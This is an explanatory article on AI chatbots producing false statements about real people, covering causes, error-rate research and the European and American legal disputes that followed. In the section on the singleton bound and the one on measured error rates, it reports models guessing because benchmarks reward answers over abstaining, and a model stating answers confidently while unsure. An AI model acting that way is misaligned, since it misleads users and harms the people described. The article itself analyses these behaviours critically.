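# AI errors about people and organizations that only their subjects can detect

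## Why the subject may be the only one who can tell

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes state false things about real people and businesses. These statements are hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a language model produces fluently, with no support in its training data or cited sources. A doubtful reader can look up the facts behind most hallucinations, but one about a private person is harder to catch because the reader and the provider (the company that offers the AI system) may both have no record to compare it with. The subject, meaning the person or organization described, usually knows that the statement is false, if it ever reaches them. Since 2023, such errors have led to complaints to European data protection authorities and to court cases in the United States, Canada and Germany.

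In an invented example, a landlord asks a chatbot about Dana, a stranger who has applied to rent a flat. The chatbot says she was born on 14 March 1981 and was convicted of fraud in 2012. Dana was actually born on 2 November 1984 and has never been charged with anything.

### What each party holds

The landlord has only the output and cannot tell from the wording which sentences are false. If the same paragraph gives Dana's employer and home town correctly, the rest looks more credible. The landlord could ask her, but it is easier to pick another applicant.

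Dana knows the truth about herself, but she can't see the chatbot's output because the exchange took place between the landlord and the provider. Typing her own name into the same chatbot may not help, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A subject who checks once and sees a harmless answer has learned little about what other people see.

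The provider has logs of the landlord's question, the answer and perhaps the web pages that the system retrieved, but it never kept a file on Dana to check the answer against. Providers also collect error reports from users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, describes a factuality test built from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. The new model made substantially fewer errors on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the landlord cannot flag an error about Dana that he does not recognize, so a test built from user reports will tend to miss errors about people the user does not know.

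If Dana learns of the answer and complains, the provider has two conflicting statements, one from a model and one from an interested party. Someone with a real fraud conviction could send the same complaint. Dana knows the answer is wrong, but she can't establish that for anyone else without supporting evidence.

### Which facts an outsider can check

How far "only the subject can tell" holds depends on the kind of fact.

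People other than the subject can also check facts held in public registers, such as court judgments, company filings and professional licences. If the chatbot names a court and a year, the landlord or the provider could ask the clerk. Access varies by country, though. American court records are mostly open to anyone who knows which court to ask, while Germany's federal register of convictions is closed to the general public, so a private landlord has to ask the applicant for her own extract.

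Negative facts are harder for outsiders to check. No office keeps a list of people who have never been sued. To confirm that Dana has a clean record, an outsider would have to search every court where a case might exist, because finding nothing in some courts doesn't rule out a case in the others. A vague accusation ("has faced fraud allegations") is therefore harder to refute than a precise one, which a single lookup can disprove. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking claims about an organization's staff. In June 2026, Techdirt carried a complaint that one news site had, within two months, quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. The foundation could tell from its own payroll that they didn't exist, but a reader who found no such names on its website might still have wondered whether the staff page was out of date.

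The subject comes closest to being the only one who can detect an error when it concerns a private fact, such as a birth date, an illness or the reason for leaving a job. A few relatives, doctors or former employers may also know the fact, but a stranger cannot ask them about it, and some of them must keep it confidential.

The system's own source also often exposes an error. An AI search summary usually links to the pages it draws on, so a reader can open them and compare. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written on poetry workshops and environmental change. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative and had nothing to do with memory. Anyone could have caught the error by opening the published paper, though Illingworth is surely right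 that he caught it "only because the paper is mine". Much of what only the subject seems to know is like this. The subject notices without effort what others would have to take time to find out, so others miss it.

### How the errors arise

The simplest cause is that some facts are rare in the training data. A language model learns by predicting text, and a fact that recurs in thousands of documents leaves a much stronger trace than one that appears once or never. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Dreaming Up Authors* using a fact about people that can be checked publicly, who wrote a given academic paper. They asked three models to name the authors for a sample of 9,108 papers in eight fields, and used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. Their error rate is the share of wrong or missing names among all the names, true and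 generated, for a paper. It exceeded 98% in all three models for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third.

A model may have information about an obscure subject that it rarely produces unaided. When Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o four author lists and asked it to pick the right one, it reached 79% accuracy (after correction for lucky guesses) even on papers with at most two citations, whose authors it almost never named unaided. They also found that in two open models, internal activations read just before the first word of the answer predicted a paper's citation count, explaining about 60% of its variation on a logarithmic scale. A provider may therefore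 be able to detect that a question concerns somebody obscure, and that the answer is likely to be a guess, even if it has no idea when Dana was born.

Conflation is a different error, in which a model attaches facts about one person or company to another, typically a namesake. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average). For each name, they retrieved five passages and told a model to write a biography from those passages alone, with citations. One biography gave Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, and the death year of an American football figure, 1970. Another, of John Hemming, combined three men. Four open models made this error often, but they are old now, and ChatGPT did markedly better even then, so the results don't show how often current models make it.

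FActScore, a standard measure of factual accuracy, splits a biography into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. The false Hanley biography scored 100% because every claim in it was true of some Dick Hanley. To catch such errors, Chiang and Lee built a stricter measure, which requires all claims about what looks like one person to be true of the same real person. Human annotators using that measure scored the affected models 8 to 16% lower. A reader who clicks every citation can still miss this kind of error, which Hanley's family would recognize.

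Association errors can affect even people whose names appear often on the web, so rarity cannot explain them. In 2024 a German court reporter entered his own name into Microsoft's Copilot and read that he had committed the kinds of crimes whose trials he had covered. This probably happened because his byline appeared on hundreds of articles full of words like "abuse" and "convicted". A model learns that his name and the crimes occur together, but can fail to learn that he was reporting on crimes other people committed. Lawyers, victims and expert witnesses face the same risk.

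Finally, an AI system can find a correct page and still summarize it wrongly. Systems such as Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, retrieve pages and then generate text from them. The generated text can misidentify a plaintiff as the defendant, present an allegation as a finding, or omit an acquittal. This kind of error is the easiest of all these for an outsider to expose, provided that the system links to the page and somebody opens it.

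### The bound for facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed mathematically that a model which predicts text well should produce falsehoods about rare facts at a rate one can estimate from its training data. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover questions, and models that may answer "I don't know".

Take a body of training text made up of N questions about birthdays with their answers. Every person has one correct date, and no pattern links one person's date to another's. Call a person a singleton if the text answers the question about their birthday exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

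err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The term δ measures miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training text. The usual training objective pushes δ towards zero.

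If N is 100 million, 20 million of the entries are singletons, and δ is zero, then sr is 0.20, the term 2/364 is 0.0055, and the term with N is about 0.0146. The model must therefore err on at least 18.0% of birthday questions. At the same sr, the minimum is 19.3% with ten billion entries and 7.7% with one million, because the correction for sample size is large when the sample is small. Kalai and colleagues round this to say that if a fifth of birthday facts appear once, the model should be expected to err on at least a fifth. The minimum is also close to the best that a calibrated model can do, since they show that some method achieves an error rate of about 20.1% with 100 million entries.

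The model's errors depend on how many facts it has seen only once, for a reason that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next item will be new. If a fifth of the entries appear only once, then about a fifth of future questions will concern people whose birthday is nowhere in the text, and a guess about them will be right one time in 365. Dana is most likely one of these people.

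The theorem is narrower than people sometimes assume. It requires that the training text contain no errors, that each fact have a single wording, and that users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, though they expect error rates to be higher where it fails. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up on the 2023 version, points out that the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements outside it, unless one makes a further assumption about how probability is spread over those statements. The result also concerns base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. It does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

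It also doesn't explain Dana's conviction. "Does she have a conviction?" has one wrong answer, so |E| is 1, the second term is 2, and the floor falls below zero. Convictions, unlike birthdays, follow a pattern. Most people have none, so a model that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. Rarity explains an invented birth date well, such as the one behind the privacy activist Max Schrems's European complaint. Explaining an invented crime, as in the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint, requires something more, such as a namesake, an association, or a question that presupposes guilt.

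Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because the tests reward it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while an abstention earns nothing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalizing wrong answers to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same blind guess loses almost nine points on average.

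### Measured error rates

The 2026 figures for current models come from tests of general knowledge, not of facts about people. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second of all models for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a broad factual test. An accuracy score counts right answers, so it does not show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and models know very little about private people. More right answers can come with more wrong ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, without access to search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 had and gave more of both. In July 2026, Anthropic had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it.

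The authorship test by Zhong and colleagues is the recent measurement closest to questions about people, but its 98% figure should be cited with the test's conditions. The models were already old when the study was published, they had no web access, and they were told to list names with no option to decline. An assistant free to search or abstain would do better, though the study did not measure by how much.

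Older tests did target people directly. *OpenAI's Latest GPT Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates, Causes Remain a Mystery* (Kicevski, 2025) describes PersonQA, an OpenAI benchmark, as a set of questions about public figures. *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (Blockchain.News, 2026) gives error rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are out of date. A chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025 is also out of date, but by contrast, every model in it had an error rate below 6% with web browsing switched on, across three tests of long answers that included the biography test FActScore.

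Browsing probably accounts for much of that gap, but it helps most with people who have information about them online. All these benchmarks can cover only people for whom an answer key exists, which means public figures, authors and people with Wikipedia pages. Someone like Dana is the only person who can supply that key, so a few studies have asked subjects to check the answers themselves.

### The legal terms

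Disputes over such errors can involve defamation, which is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that harms its subject's reputation. In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the statement was false and about them, that the defendant communicated it to at least one other person without a legal privilege to do so, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Courts have traditionally presumed harm for some accusations, such as that of a serious crime. Businesses can also sue. In Canada, the court instead presumes that a defamatory statement is false, and the defendant has to prove it true. This can decide the case when an accusation is hard to disprove.

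In American law, the degree of fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Since a 1974 Supreme Court ruling, private individuals have usually had to prove at least negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care to find out whether a statement is true. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. The Court set this standard for officials in 1964 and soon extended it to public figures. Both standards were made for human speakers, and a provider that has never seen a given output can hardly know it is false. A notice telling the provider that a particular output is false may change that.

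The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people and not companies, and a person can invoke its rights without showing damaged reputation or fault. It can cover a wrong birth date, which would rarely defame anyone. Organizations that handle personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or delete data that is not. Under Article 15 (access), a person can ask whether an organization processes data about them and obtain a copy. Under Article 16 (rectification), they can have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. Under Article 17 (erasure), they can have data deleted on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, subject to exceptions that include freedom of expression. Lawmakers wrote these rights with stored records in mind, where a clerk can find the entry, compare it with a birth certificate and change it.

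## European complaints over a birth date and an invented murder conviction

ChatGPT has no record of a person that someone could look up and correct. Since 2023, at least three people have still asked European data protection authorities to enforce their GDPR rights against its provider, OpenAI. Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, complained in Poland about the title of a paper, Max Schrems in Austria about his birth date, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen in Norway about two murders that never happened. None of them appears to have received a decision by late 2026.

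### A date that OpenAI would block but not correct

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed the birth date complaint with the Austrian authority for an unnamed public figure. Schrems, who co-founded the group, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date when asked for his birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction was impossible. The company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would also suppress all other information about him.

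Blocking answers about Schrems over a birthday would do more harm than good, because he is a public figure and people have good reasons to ask a chatbot about his lawsuits. A smaller change might have resolved much of the complaint, since noyb also objected that ChatGPT made up a date when it could have told users that it lacked the data.

Schrems had also asked, under Article 15, what data OpenAI held about him. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen's summary of the complaint, OpenAI sent only his account information and nothing from the training data. A lawyer at noyb answered that a company can clearly keep records of what it trains on. That is fair, but such records might not have explained the birth date. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model whose training data lacks a person's birthday tends to guess it. If that happened here, OpenAI would have had no source for the date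 to disclose.

The complaint rests on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR and on the rights of access and rectification. noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order the company to answer the access request in full and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

OpenAI had given Olejnik much the same reply a year earlier. When he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it credited him with a 2020 paper called "What Web Browser History Tells Us About User Activity and Privacy". The title and the date were wrong, and another passage listed several articles that he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he wrote to OpenAI asking for a correction and for the data it held on him. His lawyer describes the company's response in *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data* (Gawronski, 2023). OpenAI first treated the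 request as settled because it had stopped ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name, although he had not asked it to do so. On 18 April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information in the statement you have flagged" and offered to keep ChatGPT from generating his name.

Outsiders, including OpenAI's staff, could have checked the error about Olejnik by looking up his publications. In the replies that Gawronski quotes, the company never disputes that the title was wrong. Even after being told of the error, OpenAI said that it had no means of correcting it.

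Olejnik's complaint of August 2023 invokes Articles 15 and 16 and two broader duties. Article 5(1)(a) requires lawful, fair and transparent processing, and Article 25(1) requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. The design argument may be the more useful one against a model, because a company can hardly use the lack of a way to correct its product as an excuse when it built the product that way. Olejnik wants OpenAI to develop a correction mechanism based on a filter or module, according to a press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He also asked the Polish authority to obtain OpenAI's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of the company's processing.

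### The murders in Trondheim

The GDPR lets a non-profit group complain on a person's behalf, and noyb did so for Holmen in Norway on 20 March 2025. The complaint (noyb, 2025) reproduces the exchange, in which Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that two boys, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said that Holmen was their father and that he had been convicted of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. It also mentioned wide press coverage and the shock to the local community.

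None of this happened. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge, holds no public office and is unknown to the public. But Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and noyb calls the age gap in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. The German news site heise online reported in *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* that the ages themselves were correct, which is more than the complaint claims. These details make the answer worse for him, since a neighbour who recognized the town and the three boys would have reason to believe the rest. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

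Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got what noyb describes as a template answer. The complaint relies only on Article 5(1)(d) and does not invoke the right to rectification, perhaps because an invented murder, unlike a birth date, has no correct value to replace it. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) until it produces accurate results about him. It also requested a temporary limit on the processing of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

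Others have had trouble confirming how the answer arose. In *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions*, the German technology site The Decoder reports that it put the question to ChatGPT and four rival chatbots, and none of them produced the murder story. A namesake is an unlikely explanation, because noyb had searched newspaper archives and found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder. noyb told the site that the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts but did not share evidence. It also published only a screenshot of the answer, although Holmen had asked about his brother and other matters earlier in the same chat.

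The failed attempts to reproduce the answer are weak evidence because they came after OpenAI had changed the product, and a model can give different answers to the same question anyway. The missing chat history is a more serious gap. A chatbot generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, so Holmen may have supplied some of the true details himself. noyb says the memory function, which carries over information from earlier chats, was off, but the chatbot would still have used any earlier messages in the same chat. Part of the match could also be chance, since Trondheim is Norway's third-largest city and a story about a father has to give him some number of children. The murder story was false regardless, but these doubts leave it uncertain whether the model had true information about Holmen's family in its weights, which matters for the legal dispute.

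By the time noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) concedes this but argues that the false data may remain inside the model, and that nobody can be sure it is gone unless OpenAI fully retrains the model. The complaint also points out that the original conversation still exists. OpenAI could at least delete that conversation, which is an ordinary stored record. OpenAI told The Decoder that it was still reviewing the case, and referred to a privacy page where people can request corrections or deletions.

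### Bernklau's two complaints

Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, got a quicker response. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called him a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler who preyed on widows, and gave out his address and telephone number.

Bernklau first went to the public prosecutor in Tübingen, who declined to pursue the matter because criminal defamation requires an offender and no human had made the statements. He had more success with the Bavarian data protection authority, which raised the case with Microsoft. The false answers disappeared for a time, but then Copilot began producing them again.

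A regulator's informal approach to Microsoft stopped the accusations against Bernklau within weeks, the kind of result that the complainants against OpenAI had sought through formal proceedings. The accusations later returned, so Bernklau had to keep checking for them. A stranger who saw them then would not have known that Microsoft had already dealt with them once.

### Does the accuracy duty cover a predicted sentence?

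OpenAI has told complainants that ChatGPT predicts the next most likely word, which may not be the most accurate one. One could conclude that a sentence produced this way is not a record about anybody, and that a rule about accurate records does not apply to it. The wording of the GDPR gives this argument some support, because under Article 5(1)(d) whether data are inaccurate depends on "the purposes for which they are processed". If a chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text, a plausible falsehood might serve that purpose well enough.

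The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the purpose test in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish trainee accountant's exam script. It held that the answers were the candidate's personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct the wrong ones. The script was meant to show what he knew on the day, and the wrong answers showed it accurately. The case would be a weak analogy for a provider arguing that a false birth date accurately shows what its model predicted, because an examiner knows that a script may be full of mistakes, while a landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant wants facts.

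The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its report of May 2024, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI does not necessarily train ChatGPT to provide accurate facts, and that the training method can lead to made-up output. But it found that users are likely to take the output as accurate, including what it says about individuals, and so concluded that OpenAI must comply with the accuracy principle anyway. Britain's regulator, which applies a nearly identical law, proposed a more flexible standard in 2024, under which the accuracy required would depend on the use. A tool for writing fiction could produce made-up output, but one that people consult for facts would need to be reliable. People use a general chatbot for both, but OpenAI can hardly argue that a question about who somebody is counts as a request for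 fiction, especially now that ChatGPT answers it by searching the web.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2013, when it ruled on Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" to people who typed in a businessman's name. Google argued that the suggestions only reflected what other users had searched for. The court held that they could still infringe his personality rights, which protect a person's identity and reputation under German law. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but it had to act once it knew of a violation. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, Sandra Wachter and co-authors see the ruling as a precedent for language models. The blog adds that people expect more accuracy from full sentences than from search suggestions. But the case did not concern the GDPR, and under the ruling the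 subject still has to find the error and report it.

Even if the accuracy duty applies, a false output does not by itself prove a breach. In the Holmen complaint, noyb argues that OpenAI violated Article 5(1)(d) because the output was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent this. noyb does not identify a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take. An authority would have to name one, which might be training the model to decline questions about obscure people, searching the web before answering, or suppressing a particular claim once its subject has reported it. What counts as reasonable will also change. Correcting one fact in a model was harder in 2023 than it is now, and web search, which stopped the murder story from appearing, was not yet standard.

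OpenAI's other defence is that it warns users ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb's lawyers reply that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small notice that it may be untrue. The taskforce similarly found that such warnings help to satisfy the separate duty of transparency but are not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. They also do little for the subject, because the landlord cannot learn from a general warning which sentence about Dana is false, and Dana never sees the warning. But noyb goes too far when it treats OpenAI's statement that output may not always reflect real people as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law, because the law requires reasonable steps, and a company that takes them all may still have to warn of errors.

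A subject who asks for a correction may also have to support it with evidence. In *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice considered an Iranian refugee's request that Hungary's asylum register record him as a man. It held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason, that the existing entry is inaccurate, but a state may not demand proof of surgery. Schrems could meet such a test with a birth certificate, but it is less clear what evidence would be sufficient for someone accused of an unspecified crime in an unspecified place.

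While the parties argue over such evidence, Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person who contests the accuracy of data have its use restricted for as long as the company needs to verify it. Blocking a name is closer to this temporary restriction than to a correction, but OpenAI offered it to Schrems and Olejnik as a permanent solution.

### Does a model contain personal data?

OpenAI can meet its duty by changing the answer if the false date exists only there, but a filter would only hide a date that is also in the model. noyb holds that the date is in the model too, and that the GDPR applies to a company's internal data as much as to the data it shares.

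Hamburg's data protection authority argued the opposite in a discussion paper in July 2024. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and stores numbers that capture how they relate to one another. In the authority's view, neither the tokens nor the numbers are information about an identifiable person, and the system assembles any name in an answer afresh. The authority acknowledged that attackers can sometimes get a model to reproduce training text, but considered this too laborious to make the model itself personal data. It concluded that people can direct requests for access, correction or erasure only at the inputs and outputs of a system that uses a model, not at the model itself.

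In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. An authority can count a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board added that if a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can impose corrective measures, up to ordering the company to erase the model.

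Technical evidence supports the Board's case-by-case approach. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages of its training text, including one person's name, email address and phone number. In November 2025, in a copyright case brought by the music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. The lyrics were famous and appear many times on the web, so the ruling does not show that a model also retains a private person's birthday. But it does make it hard to maintain that a model's weights can never contain anything recognizable.

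As far as noyb could find, nobody had written the false claim that Holmen killed his sons, so the model had no such sentence to retain. heise online observed that a chatbot can produce false information about a person at any time without having stored it. This is a problem for noyb, because "delete" can then only mean changing what the model tends to produce, as there is no entry to remove. The Board's test does not fit well either, since that test is whether someone could recover data about people in the training set, and the murders were never in it. The true details, the home town and the three sons, come closest to meeting the test, provided that the model supplied them and Holmen did not.

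Hamburg and the Board agree that an answer naming a real person is personal data, so both would let Schrems and Holmen demand that ChatGPT's output about them be accurate. They differ over the remedy. Hamburg would accept an output filter that reliably stopped the false statement, with no change to the weights. The Board thinks an authority could go further if it found personal data in the model. A dependable filter would solve the practical problem for most subjects, but Bernklau's experience suggests why noyb still distrusts filters.

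### Why the files went to Dublin

No authority has yet settled these questions in any of the three cases, largely because the authorities first had to establish which of them was responsible. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, when a company processes data across several EU countries, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognized it on 15 February 2024.

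noyb tried to keep both of its complaints out of Ireland. In the Holmen complaint, it described the Dublin office as probably a pro forma address that allowed OpenAI to shelter under Irish "protection by inaction". A LinkedIn search had turned up 22 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. On noyb's reading, the American company made the decisions about the model, so it filed the complaint against that company alone. Olejnik's lawyers had made a similar argument in Poland. They relied on a French decision of 2019 against Google, in which the French authority treated Google's Irish office as irrelevant because it lacked decision-making power. The Board gave this line some support two days before the Irish recognition. It adopted an opinion under which a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it actually takes the decisions about the processing and can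 have them carried out.

The argument did not keep either complaint in the country where it was filed. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and announced that it would send the complaint to Ireland if this failed. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply to his access request, which noyb still considered incomplete. In July, the authority gave noyb two weeks to contest a notice on settlement and withheld a letter from OpenAI as confidential, but in August it confirmed that the letter was not confidential. On 6 September, it found that the case did not fall under Austrian jurisdiction alone. The file reached a complaint-handling unit in Dublin on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb submitted the complaint. In October 2026, the case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed it as pending.

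Norway was faster, and Holmen's complaint had moved to Ireland by 30 June 2025, a little over three months after filing. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026. The Irish authority has also been busier, with contacts from the public up 45% in 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*.

Poland kept its case, and the Polish authority, UODO, announced on 20 September 2023 that it was examining Olejnik's complaint. It stressed that every company must process accurate data. His lawyers welcomed the announcement two months later in a *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint*. In May 2025, the authority's president told the news service MLex to expect a decision within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision appears to have followed, and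 a judgment from Rome has since made it riskier for Poland to issue one.

### Italy's annulled fine

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act on ChatGPT's errors about people. It opened an investigation after a fault on 20 March 2023 showed users the titles of other people's chats, and ten days later it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. One concern behind the ban, according to Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), was that some of the information ChatGPT provided did not match the facts, which made the personal data inaccurate.

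On 11 April 2023, the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. One required an online tool through which people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The Garante thus accepted from the start that a provider might be unable to correct a model, a week before OpenAI told Olejnik the same. OpenAI replied on 28 April that it was still researching rectification, and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through its form for objections and deletions. The Board's taskforce later noted the same practice of steering people towards erasure when rectification was not feasible.

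In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the violations for which the Garante imposed the fine: failure to notify it of the data breach, lack of a demonstrated legal basis for training, shortcomings in the privacy policy, missing age checks, and failure to carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered. Inaccuracy is not on the list, although the decision has sometimes been taken for a ruling against hallucinations. The Garante told the court that it had sent Ireland its files on continuing violations. Inaccuracy may have been among these, since ChatGPT was still making errors about people.

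The Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026. The court relied on the Board's 2019 opinion on companies that open a European establishment during an investigation. Under that opinion, any case without a final decision passes to the new lead authority. The Garante objected that this applied only to continuing violations, and that the ones it had punished were already complete. The court disagreed, partly because the Board had written that the issue arises "mainly", and so not only, with continuing violations. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January 2024, but in the court's view should have handed it over the next month.

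The court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga noted in an analysis reported by PPC Land. The Garante has removed the decision from its website, "temporarily" according to its notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind that any European authority had adopted.

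The judgment does not bind Polish courts, but its reasoning closely fits Olejnik's case. He also complained before February 2024, and the Polish authority had not ruled by then. If the authority ruled against OpenAI now, the company could raise the objection that succeeded in Rome.

### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. The proposal would leave the accuracy principle and the right to rectification unchanged but affect how people can use them. It would confirm that companies may rely on their legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information counts as personal only for a company that has reasonable means of identifying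 the person. An answer that names Dana would still be personal data, but providers could newly argue that the model weights used to produce it are not. In February 2026, the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

Another amendment would let companies refuse or charge for an access request if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. This could affect someone who wants to find out what a chatbot tells others about them in order to sue for defamation.

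The EU also adopted a regulation in late 2025 to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It will apply from April 2027 and generally give the lead authority 15 months to complete its investigation, with up to 12 more for complex cases. If the 15-month limit had applied from the day Schrems's complaint reached the Irish complaint unit, it would have expired in April 2026.

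## Walters v. OpenAI: a false accusation that its reader did not believe

In April 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, threatened what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT's answers. *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (Reuters, 2023) reported that members of the public had told him the chatbot named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. It also said he had gone to prison. Hood was in fact the whistleblower, as the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) pointed out. This was probably an association error like the one about the court reporter Martin Bernklau. Anyone who read press reports of the scandal could have caught it.

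Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to remove the statements, according to the Batemans Bay Post, but by February 2024 he had dropped the case. He said in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* that cost was "a huge factor", because suing would have taken tens of thousands of dollars he did not have.

The first ruling came instead from a county court in the US state of Georgia. Mark Walters, who hosts two national radio programmes on gun rights, sued OpenAI in June 2023 over an answer ChatGPT had given one journalist. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025 she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. She gave three independent grounds: the answer had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could recover no damages. Walters's lawyer told the ABA Journal that he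 was considering the options. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), a review of the case a year later, mentions no appeal. Because it came from a trial court, the order does not bind judges in other cases.

### How the journalist found the error

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs from the chat logs what he did next.

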